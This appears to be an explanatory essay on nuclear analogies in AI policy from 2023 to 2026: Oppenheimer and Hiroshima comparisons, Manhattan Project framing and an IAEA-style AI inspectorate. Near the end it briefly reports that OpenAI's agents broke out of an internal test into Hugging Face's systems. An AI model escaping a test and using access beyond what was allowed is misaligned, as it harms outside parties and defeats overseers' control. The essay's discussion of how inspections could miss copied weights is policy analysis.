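# The "Oppenheimer moment" and "Hiroshima moment" comparisons in AI policy debate since 2023

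## Where did the "Oppenheimer moment" comparison come from, and what did it mean?

An "Oppenheimer moment" is the point at which the makers of a powerful technology face their responsibility for it. It is named after J. Robert Oppenheimer (1904–1967), the American physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Since 2023, AI researchers, company executives, politicians and journalists have applied the phrase to artificial intelligence, without agreeing on what should follow. A related phrase, "Hiroshima moment" or "AI Hiroshima", means a sudden AI catastrophe large enough to force governments to act. Some people who use it want to prevent such an event, while others think only a catastrophe like that will produce serious rules.

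The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" caught on in July 2023, when Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* reached cinemas. People in and around the AI industry were already comparing their work to the atomic bomb, in one case four years earlier, so the film's publicity doesn't fully explain the comparison. But the claim that AI researchers themselves used the phrase comes mostly from Nolan.

### The history behind the name

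In December 1938 physicists discovered that a uranium nucleus could split in two. Others soon confirmed that one split could set off a chain reaction and release far more energy than any conventional explosive. The United States set up the Manhattan Project to build a bomb before Nazi Germany could. Many of its physicists had fled the Third Reich, and Mecklin (2023) recounts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they knew capable colleagues had stayed behind and were working on a German bomb.

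Oppenheimer ran the project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. His team set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The attacks killed as many as 200,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *'Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world'*, which adapts a 2023 interview with Nolan on the radio programme *Fresh Air*.

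Oppenheimer's public doubts came after the bombings. *The world reckons with a new 'Oppenheimer moment'*, a Washington Post analysis from July 2023 reprinted in News India Times, reports that he told President Harry Truman he felt he had "blood on his hands". Truman complained to aides about the "crybaby scientist". Oppenheimer argued for international control of nuclear technology, but that effort failed along with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946. He also opposed the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon.

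In 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was a Soviet spy, and President Dwight Eisenhower cut off his access to secrets. After 19 days of hearings a government board refused to restore it, and in June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission permanently revoked his security clearance. The Post's columnist attributed the decision mainly to Oppenheimer's left-wing sympathies before the war, while Mecklin holds that his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was the key reason. The US energy secretary vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

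Someone who invokes Oppenheimer may mean the director who pressed on with the test or the adviser whom the government shut out nine years later. An AI executive could draw quite different lessons from the two.

### Who made the comparison before the film?

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It reached a million users in as little as five days, and in early February Fortune (2023) reported that it had become the fastest-growing app in history. By the end of March, more than a thousand AI experts and technology leaders had called for a pause in work on such systems. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed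 it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not.

The nuclear comparison in that sentence was deliberate. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued seven weeks before the film opened on 21 July, quoted Oppenheimer's recollection that "we knew the world would not be the same". The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that people now needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the bomb existed. This is a slightly awkward use of Oppenheimer, whose best-known warnings came after the bomb, but it shows that Hendrycks wanted the discussion about AI to start earlier.

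Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had drawn on the same history long before. NZ Herald (2023) carried a New York Times profile, first published on 31 March 2023, in which the reporter Cade Metz described a dinner with him. Altman compared OpenAI to the Manhattan Project, which he said was on the same scale and was "the level of ambition we aspire to". He also paraphrased Oppenheimer, saying "Technology happens because it is possible", and pointed out that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday.

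Altman made these remarks at a dinner in the summer of 2019, days after Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, though readers first saw them in the spring of 2023. They are mostly about scale and inevitability. Altman also wondered aloud whether he was doing something good or "really bad", but he did not connect that worry to Oppenheimer.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and told the New York Times about his fears for the technology he had helped to create. When people used to ask how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would answer with Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Oppenheimer made the remark at his 1954 hearing, adding that you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success.

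The Post's columnist repeated the line as Hinton's justification for working on AI but left out the next sentence in the Times: "He does not say that anymore." Hinton was describing an excuse he had given up. A 2023 blog post, *'The Godfather of AI' Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, does quote that sentence. The blogger also mentioned having written for some years about what he called the "Oppenheimer Principle", so the idea was circulating outside the laboratories too.

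At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or "more like the atom bomb", whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He said nobody in the room knew, because the answer "has not yet been written", and that it was partly up to Congress to write it. Both remarks are in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

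Altman, who testified after him, used the more favorable of the two comparisons, speaking of a potential "printing press moment" that would need safeguards (CNN, 2023). Senator Lindsey Graham also compared AI to the atom bomb, according to Gizmodo's *Sen. Josh Hawley Says AI Could Be the Next Printing Press*, even though all three witnesses played down the more catastrophic scenarios.

Less formal evidence supports this. In *The Apocalyptic Optimism of Christopher Nolan*, the journalist Maria Streshinsky (2023) wrote that she sought her WIRED interview with Nolan because she had heard people compare the present to the mid-1940s "over and over", in the office, in meetings and in conversations about technology. She had also been at the TED conference in Vancouver, where many of the speakers on generative AI brought up nuclear weapons. The interview was public by 21 June, when Paul (2023) summarised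 it in *Christopher Nolan draws parallels between AI and Oppenheimer in recent interview*.

Fewer of these early comparisons were independent of the film than their dates suggest. Nolan was already giving interviews in mid-May. The historian Richard Rhodes, who wrote *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, discussed the likeness between AI progress and the Manhattan Project on the Dwarkesh Podcast that month, but the episode notes also list "consulting on the Nolan movie" among its subjects. Streshinsky disclosed that she had helped edit a biography of Oppenheimer that her mother co-wrote, so she may have been quicker than most to notice the parallel. Altman's dinner in 2019 is the clearest independent case, and it shows that the comparison did not begin with the film. The other cases show it spreading before the film opened.

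### What did Nolan say, and whom was he quoting?

A few days before the release, Nolan joined a panel after a preview screening in New York. The moderator, television journalist Chuck Todd, asked whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer as physics advanced. Nolan said he hoped so, and turned to AI. He said that when he talked to leading AI researchers, "they literally refer to this – right now – as their Oppenheimer moment". He added that they were looking to history to ask what responsibilities scientists have for new technologies with unintended consequences.

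He named none of them. No AI researcher was on stage to confirm or qualify the claim. GameSpot's *Chris Nolan Talks "Terrifying Possibilities" Of AI* lists the panel as Nolan, the director of Los Alamos, the physicists Carlo Rovelli and Kip Thorne, and Oppenheimer's biographer Kai Bird. On *Fresh Air* the following month, Nolan repeated the claim, this time about "a lot of the researchers in AI", again without naming any. The Post's columnist chose two names, Hinton and Altman, and called them this generation's Oppenheimers "by Nolan's conceit".

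The remark also changed as others repeated it. Geraghty, in *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'*, reported it accurately in the body of the article, but the headline turned what researchers had supposedly said about themselves into Nolan's own warning about the technology. By late September, Weil (2023) had applied the label to Altman in *The Oppenheimer of Our Age*, a profile for *New York* magazine.

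Nolan's account has some independent support. The Times columnist Kevin Roose spent weeks inside Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, and published his account on 11 July, ten days before the film opened. Roose (2023) wrote in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that some employees "compared themselves to modern-day Robert Oppenheimers", weighing moral choices about a technology that could alter the course of history. Rhodes's book was popular among them.

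The Los Alamos story probably appeals to AI developers partly because its physicists also continued their work despite a risk of catastrophe. Before the Trinity test, they considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life. Nolan told Mecklin that they judged the possibility small, could not eliminate it, and went ahead. One Anthropic worker told Roose there was a 20 percent chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within a decade.

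Roose's employees are also anonymous, and they all come from one company with about 160 staff and an unusual preoccupation with catastrophe. Along with the earlier remarks by Altman and Hinton, his account makes it quite believable that researchers said something like this to Nolan. But we can't tell from it how many did, or who brought up Oppenheimer first. Researchers could easily have mentioned Oppenheimer because they were talking to the director of *Oppenheimer*. Nolan's famous sentence is weak evidence of how AI researchers in general saw themselves in 2023, because it is second-hand and he was promoting a film.

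### What did Nolan think of the analogy?

Nolan's own view was more guarded than the headlines. He told Streshinsky that the bomb was "the best analogy" for the danger of unthinkingly releasing a new technology on the world, but also that it was "in a class of its own" among technologies that have endangered the world. AI did not come up in his mid-May interview with Mecklin, where he said he intended the film partly to restate the danger of nuclear weapons.

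Nolan saw two differences in particular between AI and the bomb. The physicists of the 1940s regarded fission as a fact of nature that someone would inevitably discover, and he thought one would be "very hard-pressed to make that argument about AI". Altman had made a similar argument over dinner, borrowing it from Oppenheimer. Building the bomb had also taken a vast industrial effort, involving about 500,000 people as Nolan recalled, so it is still easy to spot a country attempting it. He did not think AI development would be as easy to spot.

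He singled out "the abdication of responsibility" as the danger. Companies already used the word "algorithm" to avoid answering for what they did, he said, and AI would make this easier. The more godlike the powers people attribute to AI, the more easily whoever deployed it can blame the machine. At the New York panel, he said that AI systems would eventually be in charge of nuclear weapons, and that if people treated such a system as separate from those programming and using it, "we're doomed". He also criticized calls for an international AI agency, which he described as an old political trick of the technology companies.

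Nolan's view is in some tension with the statement of 30 May, whose signatories were worried about what advanced AI might do to humanity. He granted that there was a real danger, but he thought that talk of an all-powerful AI could itself help people avoid responsibility. Both positions are about responsibility, but a researcher could lose sleep over extinction, as some at Anthropic evidently did, without accepting liability for anything the company's chatbot does this year.

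### "Oppenheimer" and "Hiroshima"

Speakers often conflate the two comparisons, understandably, since the bombing of Hiroshima came only three weeks after the Trinity test. An "Oppenheimer moment" concerns the conscience of the people who build a technology, and a researcher can have one before anyone is harmed. A "Hiroshima moment" is an event with victims that shocks governments.

The Hiroshima comparison is loose in one respect, because Hiroshima was a deliberate attack, ordered by the government that had paid for the bomb, whereas many of the AI catastrophes that people fear would be accidents. People who have an accident in mind sometimes refer to a Chernobyl-scale disaster instead, after the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986. The "Hiroshima AI Process" of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, is simply named after the city that hosted the group's 2023 summit.

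Nolan came closest to the Hiroshima idea in November 2023, in a conversation with the journalist Ross Andersen for *The Atlantic*, published as *Christopher Nolan on the Promise and Peril of Technology* (Andersen, 2023). He said Oppenheimer seemed to have had a notion that "until the bomb is used, people won't really understand it", and called this "a pretty extreme rationalization". The notion gave the bomb's builders a reason to let it be used. People who now predict that governments will regulate AI only after a catastrophe share this view of how the public learns, but most of them are making a forecast, and many use it to argue for acting sooner.

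## What did different speakers use the Oppenheimer comparison to argue for?

Between 2023 and 2026, some speakers used Oppenheimer's life to argue for regulating AI, and others used it to argue for building weapons with AI. His life could support both arguments largely because speakers focused on different periods of it. Those who wanted rules tended to start with his warnings after 1945, while those who wanted faster development started with the beginning of the war, when the danger was that Germany might build an atomic bomb.

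### Laws and treaties

In a 2023 Scientific American article, *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, used Oppenheimer's warnings to argue that Congress should regulate AI. Markey wrote that Oppenheimer had wanted the United States to work with even its worst enemies to control the dangerous side of nuclear technology, but that the country castigated him and built hydrogen bombs instead. To avoid a repeat, Markey asked Congress to start with three of his own bills: the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the Algorithmic Justice and Online Transparency Act, and a bill to prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons.

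Only the last of these has much to do with Oppenheimer. The failure of nuclear diplomacy in the 1940s is not a reason to pass a law on children's data, though such a law may be a good idea. Markey made a better connection in the same article. Uranium mining and atmospheric testing caused cancer among residents of New Mexico, Marshall Islanders and members of the Navajo Nation, which supports his demand that AI rules start with the communities most exposed to harm.

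Markey's closest parallel to the bomb was an experiment in which researchers asked an AI model to design chemical weapons and got 40,000 candidates in six hours. None of the three bills addresses that use of AI. Markey also did not propose a treaty or agency, although Oppenheimer himself had advocated international control and OpenAI proposed an international inspectorate that same year. He asked only that the country be open to working with "allies and adversaries alike".

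Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, applied the comparison to weapons, where it fits better. On 29 and 30 April 2024, his government held a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with minimal human oversight. In a submission to the United Nations, Austria reported more than 1,000 participants and delegates from 144 states. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which sent 60 people, called it the largest meeting on the subject held outside the UN.

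"This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation," Schallenberg said, warning that "the preventative window" for action was closing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*. The closing summary repeated the phrase. Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* reports that the final statement also affirmed a commitment to work for "an international legal instrument".

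Schallenberg's conclusion follows from the comparison about as well as any of these. Like Oppenheimer, he wanted governments to agree on limits to a weapon. The timing fits less well, because Oppenheimer argued for international control after Hiroshima and lost, whereas Schallenberg wanted rules in advance. He may already have been late, since TechCentral (2024) carried an agency report that day on the spread of autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine and Gaza, where planners were using algorithms and drones to help decide whether to strike.

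Within days the campaign group ControlAI had extended the phrase to AI in general. Its *AI is Facing its 'Oppenheimer Moment'* (2024) quoted Schallenberg and called for binding rules on the whole industry, citing $25.2 billion of investment in generative AI and the arrival of Anthropic's chatbot on iPhones. The governments in Vienna had met to discuss weapons, so their attendance lends little support to such rules, though there may be a good case for them.

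### Building AI weapons

Alex Karp runs Palantir, whose software American and allied forces use for target selection and mission planning. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, published in the New York Times four days after the film *Oppenheimer* opened, Karp (2023) argued that the United States must build AI weapons because its adversaries would do so regardless and would punish any hesitation. He quoted Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark, which Hinton had stopped repeating, and a 1947 lecture in which Oppenheimer said the physicists "have known sin", and he mentioned Oppenheimer's loss of his security clearance.

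Karp called fears about AI "not unjustified" and asked for guardrails on its ability to connect itself to power grids, defense networks and air traffic control. But he opposed a pause in development and the attitude of engineers who build advertising algorithms but refuse to write software for the Marines.

Karp's argument rests on a letter he recalls at the end of the essay, not on Oppenheimer's remorse. The letter, prepared by Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard in the summer of 1939, urged President Roosevelt to look into a bomb quickly. That is a fair precedent for arming against a dangerous rival, but the rival, Nazi Germany, surrendered in May 1945 without a bomb. Karp does not mention that by July, Szilard had organized a petition, signed by 70 scientists, asking Truman not to use the weapon on Japan unless Japan had first refused to surrender.

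Karp's argument therefore depends a good deal on whether today's rivals are as threatening as Germany seemed then, and he doesn't say which adversaries he means or how far along they are. Meyer (2023), in *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, wrote the next day that China's military AI might justify closer ties between the armed forces and industry, but that if so, "the knockout evidence isn't public". Meyer also warned about self-interest. Karp had disclosed that Palantir had a stake in the debate, then described its interests and the country's as "fundamentally aligned", which a skeptic would want him to demonstrate.

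His position has barely changed since. In April 2026, Palantir posted a 22-point manifesto drawn from a book he co-wrote. The manifesto repeated his line about adversaries who won't pause for "theatrical debates" and added that the atomic age is ending and AI will be the basis of the next era of deterrence. It had drawn 32 million views, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

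In his original essay, Karp quoted the game theorist Thomas Schelling's point that violence must be anticipated to coerce anyone, yet he described AI's capabilities as "far less visible" than the bomb's. Karp didn't address the objection that a government has less reason to be deterred if it can't see what a rival's AI would do to it.

### Who should answer for the decision?

Michael Klare, defense correspondent of *The Nation*, treated Oppenheimer as a culprit. *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* (Klare, October 2025) defines such a moment as one when senior officials unleash a potentially cataclysmic technology without knowing the consequences or adopting rigorous safeguards. Klare's historical example was the summer of 1945, when Oppenheimer's laboratory sped up its work even though Germany's defeat had removed the original motive for the bomb. He applied the comparison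 to President Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025. Six months before its release, Trump had rescinded a Biden order that required companies to test advanced models for failures.

Klare's comparison works fairly well as a charge of official recklessness. Trump said, in almost those words, that the technology could do "bad as well as good", and he treated the danger as a further reason to develop it first. But Truman's name would suit Klare's definition better than Oppenheimer's, because Oppenheimer ran a laboratory, while the decision to bomb Japan was President Truman's.

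The dangers also differ in kind. The bomb was dangerous because it worked, whereas much of Klare's evidence concerns AI that malfunctions, such as chatbots that make things up or an unmanned naval vessel that capsized another boat near a California harbor. His argument that rivals will soon match any lead the United States gains is stronger, since the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

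*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published on 16 March 2026, portrays Truman much more favorably. It starts from the film's Oval Office scene, where Oppenheimer confesses his guilt and Truman replies that the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki care about who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Erik Torenberg observes that everyone in the story assumes the government will decide how to use the weapon.

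Torenberg then imagines that a private company, the McBombalds Corporation, had built the bomb. The company offers Truman bombs with a kill switch that disarms them near populated areas, and keeps its own arsenal, whose kill switches it can turn off. He grants that the right response isn't obvious, but objects to any company having more access to such a weapon than the government has. He says that critics must explain who else deserves the power, and that until they do, "America is all we have."

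He was referring to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Gioino (2026) had covered the dispute earlier that month in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*. Anthropic would not allow unrestricted military use of its models. The blogger Spicker lists weapons development and autonomous lethal systems among the uses the company ruled out.

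Andreessen Horowitz had a financial interest in this argument because it invests in defense companies under the label "American Dynamism". Four days before Torenberg's essay, the firm posted *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026), an interview recorded at its American Dynamism summit in Washington. Torenberg doesn't mention any of this in the essay, though a standard notice below it links to a list of the firm's investments.

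Torenberg's conclusion depends on AI being the kind of weapon that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supposedly thinks it is, as Torenberg openly says. But he is too quick to call it "circumstantial" that a government agency ran the Manhattan Project. The state had paid for the bomb and owned it, which is a large part of why nobody questioned Truman's authority over it. A supplier that refuses certain contract terms is in a different position, at least while the government can buy from a competitor. If one company's model were far ahead of all the others, Torenberg's worry would be much harder to dismiss.

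Another problem with giving the decision to the state is that moving it from Amodei to a president would still leave it with one person. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for the defense website War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) points out that an American president alone can order a nuclear launch. Members of Congress have proposed limits on that power, and most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with it. Gibbons sees a similar danger in AI, where the head of one company can decide to release a model that eventually harms millions.

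Another group of writers puts the responsibility back on the scientists. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, published by the progressive news site Common Dreams on 4 December 2026, draws the lesson that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and therefore a profound responsibility. The responsibility follows if they have the influence, but the Manhattan Project is mixed evidence that they do. Szilard's petition did not stop the bombings, and an earlier Common Dreams article opposing any new Manhattan Project for AI describes the physicist Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist who resigned from the original on ethical grounds.

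Tallarita (2026) offers a bleaker reading in *Why would anyone build it?* He went through Rhodes's history of the bomb to find out why the physicists kept going, and concluded that people will almost certainly build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in most domains) if it is feasible, for some of the same reasons. But from a single resignation we mostly learn how few scientists tried to leave, not what a hundred of them could have done.

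In a small test case for AI, Google employees pressured the company in 2018 into giving up a Pentagon project on drone targeting and surveillance. Another Scientific American article describes this as a success for the workers, but Meyer notes that Palantir then took over the work. The employees influenced Google but apparently didn't have much influence over the Pentagon.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

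American officials have also used the bomb as an example of what a national effort can achieve, usually leaving out Oppenheimer's doubts. In 2024, Gibbons recounts, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, while visiting Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the original project's sites. His department also posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. But the columnist Thomas Friedman used this version of the comparison to urge the United States and China to regulate AI together.

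*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the proposal as mobilizing public and private talent around AI infrastructure. CSIS notes that Wright linked the effort to a revival of nuclear power to supply the electricity.

Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies of this sort are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. Governments keep their nuclear weapons to themselves, whereas companies release AI models to the public, and the harm comes later, when someone uses a model to develop a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. She wants the US government to have "space and time" to deal with these threats, and a race would leave it with less of both.

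AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that the case for racing partly defeats itself. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing say, China would rationally regard an American project as a threat to its existence, and the project could provoke the conflict it was supposed to win. The article calls this the "Manhattan Trap" and warns that haste would also make it easier to lose control of the systems.

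Supporters of a national effort make their best reply when they drop the idea of a crash program. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the Manhattan Project's real lessons are talent and steady research funding, and that China is applying them while America risks forgetting them. This argument avoids much of the criticism because a country can train scientists and fund laboratories without racing anyone to superintelligence.

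It also leaves out most of what made the Manhattan Project distinctive. That project was a rush to build one device, and it cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year. According to Klare, five AI companies were expected to spend $320 billion on construction in 2025 alone, or roughly 1 percent of GDP. With that much private money already going into AI, a government project would need a justification other than funding, such as electricity supply, security or public control over what the companies build.

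### Did the film change opinion about AI?

There appears to be no poll or experiment that measured the effect of *Oppenheimer* on opinion about AI, so its influence on policy is unmeasured. The Scientific American article on scientists' responsibility suggests, plausibly but without offering evidence, that making a film about Oppenheimer signals to today's researchers what society values. Comparing polls from before and after the film's release in July 2023 wouldn't isolate its effect, because ChatGPT's growth and the extinction statement were changing the debate in the same months. A proper test would be to show the film to a random half of a group and then ask everyone in the group about AI.

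Some advocates drew on the film, most obviously Torenberg, who based an essay on one of its scenes. There is less evidence that it changed anyone's position. Markey had introduced his bill on AI and nuclear launches in April 2023, three months before the film's release. As Meyer points out, Karp had already said that year that employees unhappy with Palantir's military contracts should leave.

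## What would an "IAEA for AI" do, and what became of the proposal?

The nuclear comparison produced one fairly concrete proposal, an international inspectorate for the most powerful AI projects. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI put the idea forward in May 2023 and Altman was still raising it in 2026, but as of December 2026 no international organization can inspect an AI company's systems, order an audit or hold back a model.

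### What did OpenAI propose?

Altman named the IAEA as a precedent in his Senate testimony, as the historian Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Six days later, on 22 May 2023, he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published the proposal, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought AI might, within ten years, exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

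They wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for projects of that kind. The agency would cover any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the computing power used to train or run a system). It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether systems met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely a company deployed a system and set the level of security around it.

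Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the rules such an agency might later require, and individual countries would then implement them. The agency would deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and would leave each country to decide what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects could build anything below a "significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. The proposal exempted the AI of 2023 on the grounds that its risks were comparable to those of other internet technologies.

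The proposal did not specify a figure for the threshold or what would happen to a country that refused inspection. The choice between compute and capability matters because an inspector can measure compute during training but can test capability only once there is a model.

Altman repeated the suggestion in Abu Dhabi on 6 June, according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (2023). On 12 June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told reporters that he would favor an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one. He was less specific on 18 July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI. He welcomed some governments' calls for a new UN body and listed the IAEA as one possible model, alongside the civil aviation agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research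 but does not conduct inspections.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) later wrote in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that Guterres had proposed an IAEA equivalent for AI, which fits his June remark better than his July one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more tentative still. He told the Guardian in October 2023 that the world should start with something like the climate panel, then build an international laboratory for AI safety research, and maybe one day have an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems.

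### How does the IAEA check nuclear material?

The IAEA's system of checks, called safeguards, is mostly accounting. A country that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material and the design of the facilities that hold it to the agency, and must report changes. Inspectors then visit to count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples, and they compare the results with the country's records. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it.

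When the figures don't match, the inspectors ask for an explanation. If they don't get a satisfactory one, the agency's director general reports the problem to its 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find the country in breach of its obligations and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The agency also sets a threshold for how much missing material should cause concern. This "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235), and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. The agency schedules inspections to detect the loss of one significant quantity in time for governments to react.

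### What would inspectors do at a training run?

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 100,000 specialized chips for 90 days. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run will take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, the data center will draw 140 megawatts and use about 300 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days.

The company's government would declare the data center, its chips and the planned training run. Inspectors would check the chips' serial numbers against the manufacturer's sales records and the electricity use against the utility's meter. Seals on the racks would show whether anyone had moved chips between visits, and monitoring equipment could record when the chips were working.

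Suppose the declared run accounts for only 200 of the 300 gigawatt-hours. The rest could have gone to a second, secret training run, to answering customers' questions on the same chips, or to a failed run that the company abandoned. The meter shows only that the chips were busy, so the inspectors would need the company's logs to find out what the chips were doing. If the company refused to hand over the logs, the agency could take the case to its governing board, as the IAEA does.

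These checks would miss a stolen model. A trained model consists of numbers called weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so every chip, seal and meter reading would still match.

Better algorithms would cause a slower problem by reducing the computation needed to train a capable model. If researchers halved that amount, a rival could match a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations using only 1.5 × 10²⁶, and an agency that inspected only runs above 2 × 10²⁶ would not inspect the rival's run. The agency could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then inspect more of the smaller developers whom OpenAI wanted to exempt.

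Researchers who study compute regulation have reached similar conclusions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. One group of scholars in the review favors controlling chips because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. They concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Another scholar thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms control, provided governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

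So an inspectorate could probably establish who was carrying out very large training runs at declared sites. OpenAI's proposal also required it to judge whether the resulting model was safe, and nuclear safeguards offer little help with that. IAEA inspectors measure quantities of material, and there is no equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium that would apply to a model's tendency to deceive its users.

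### Is the IAEA the wrong model?

Specialists disagreed about the idea early on. An essay published by the think tank CIRSD listed Altman and the AI ethics experts Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus among the idea's supporters, and the opponents it named came from the nuclear field. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) said that the model "would not work at all well".

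Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation specialist, replied to OpenAI within three weeks, on 9 June, in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023). He argued that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and what it is. Hatz also lists him among the critics who object that AI is digital and hard to detect.

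The chip-counting reply addresses the detection of new training runs but not of copied models. There is now more evidence about how AI could cause harm than Stewart had. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. The incident shows AI systems getting out of a test and into a real company's computers, which is still a long way from a global catastrophe.

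Stewart's point about agreement has held up well. The UN's first global meeting on AI governance, in July 2026, drew more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments, which would have to create an inspectorate, were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

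Another common objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the IAEA deals with a narrow one. Uranium for most power reactors is enriched to less than 5 percent and uranium for weapons to around 90 percent, so inspectors can tell them apart by measurement. But the same AI model can find security flaws for a hospital or for someone attacking it. OpenAI's threshold avoids this difficulty because it selects projects by their power, regardless of purpose, which keeps the number of inspected companies small. It doesn't, however, help an inspector who has to decide which uses of a powerful model to allow.

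Critics also point out that private companies develop most advanced AI, whereas governments built the first bombs. This objection seems weaker, because private utilities run nuclear power stations in several countries, and their governments answer to the IAEA for those stations. A government could license AI companies on similar terms, although it would have to protect their trade secrets during inspections.

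A more serious difficulty is that the IAEA's compulsory checks on all nuclear material apply only to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. In the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, the agency inspects only what those states offer. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. An AI inspectorate that exempted these two countries would miss nearly everything it was meant to monitor, so both would have to accept much more inspection than they have for nuclear material.

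Nolan was questioning the companies' motives when he called demands for an agency "the oldest political trick", and OpenAI's post gave him some grounds, because in it OpenAI asked for strict oversight of systems that did not yet exist and light treatment for the ones it was selling. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (September 2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week since their first calls to "pace the frontier".

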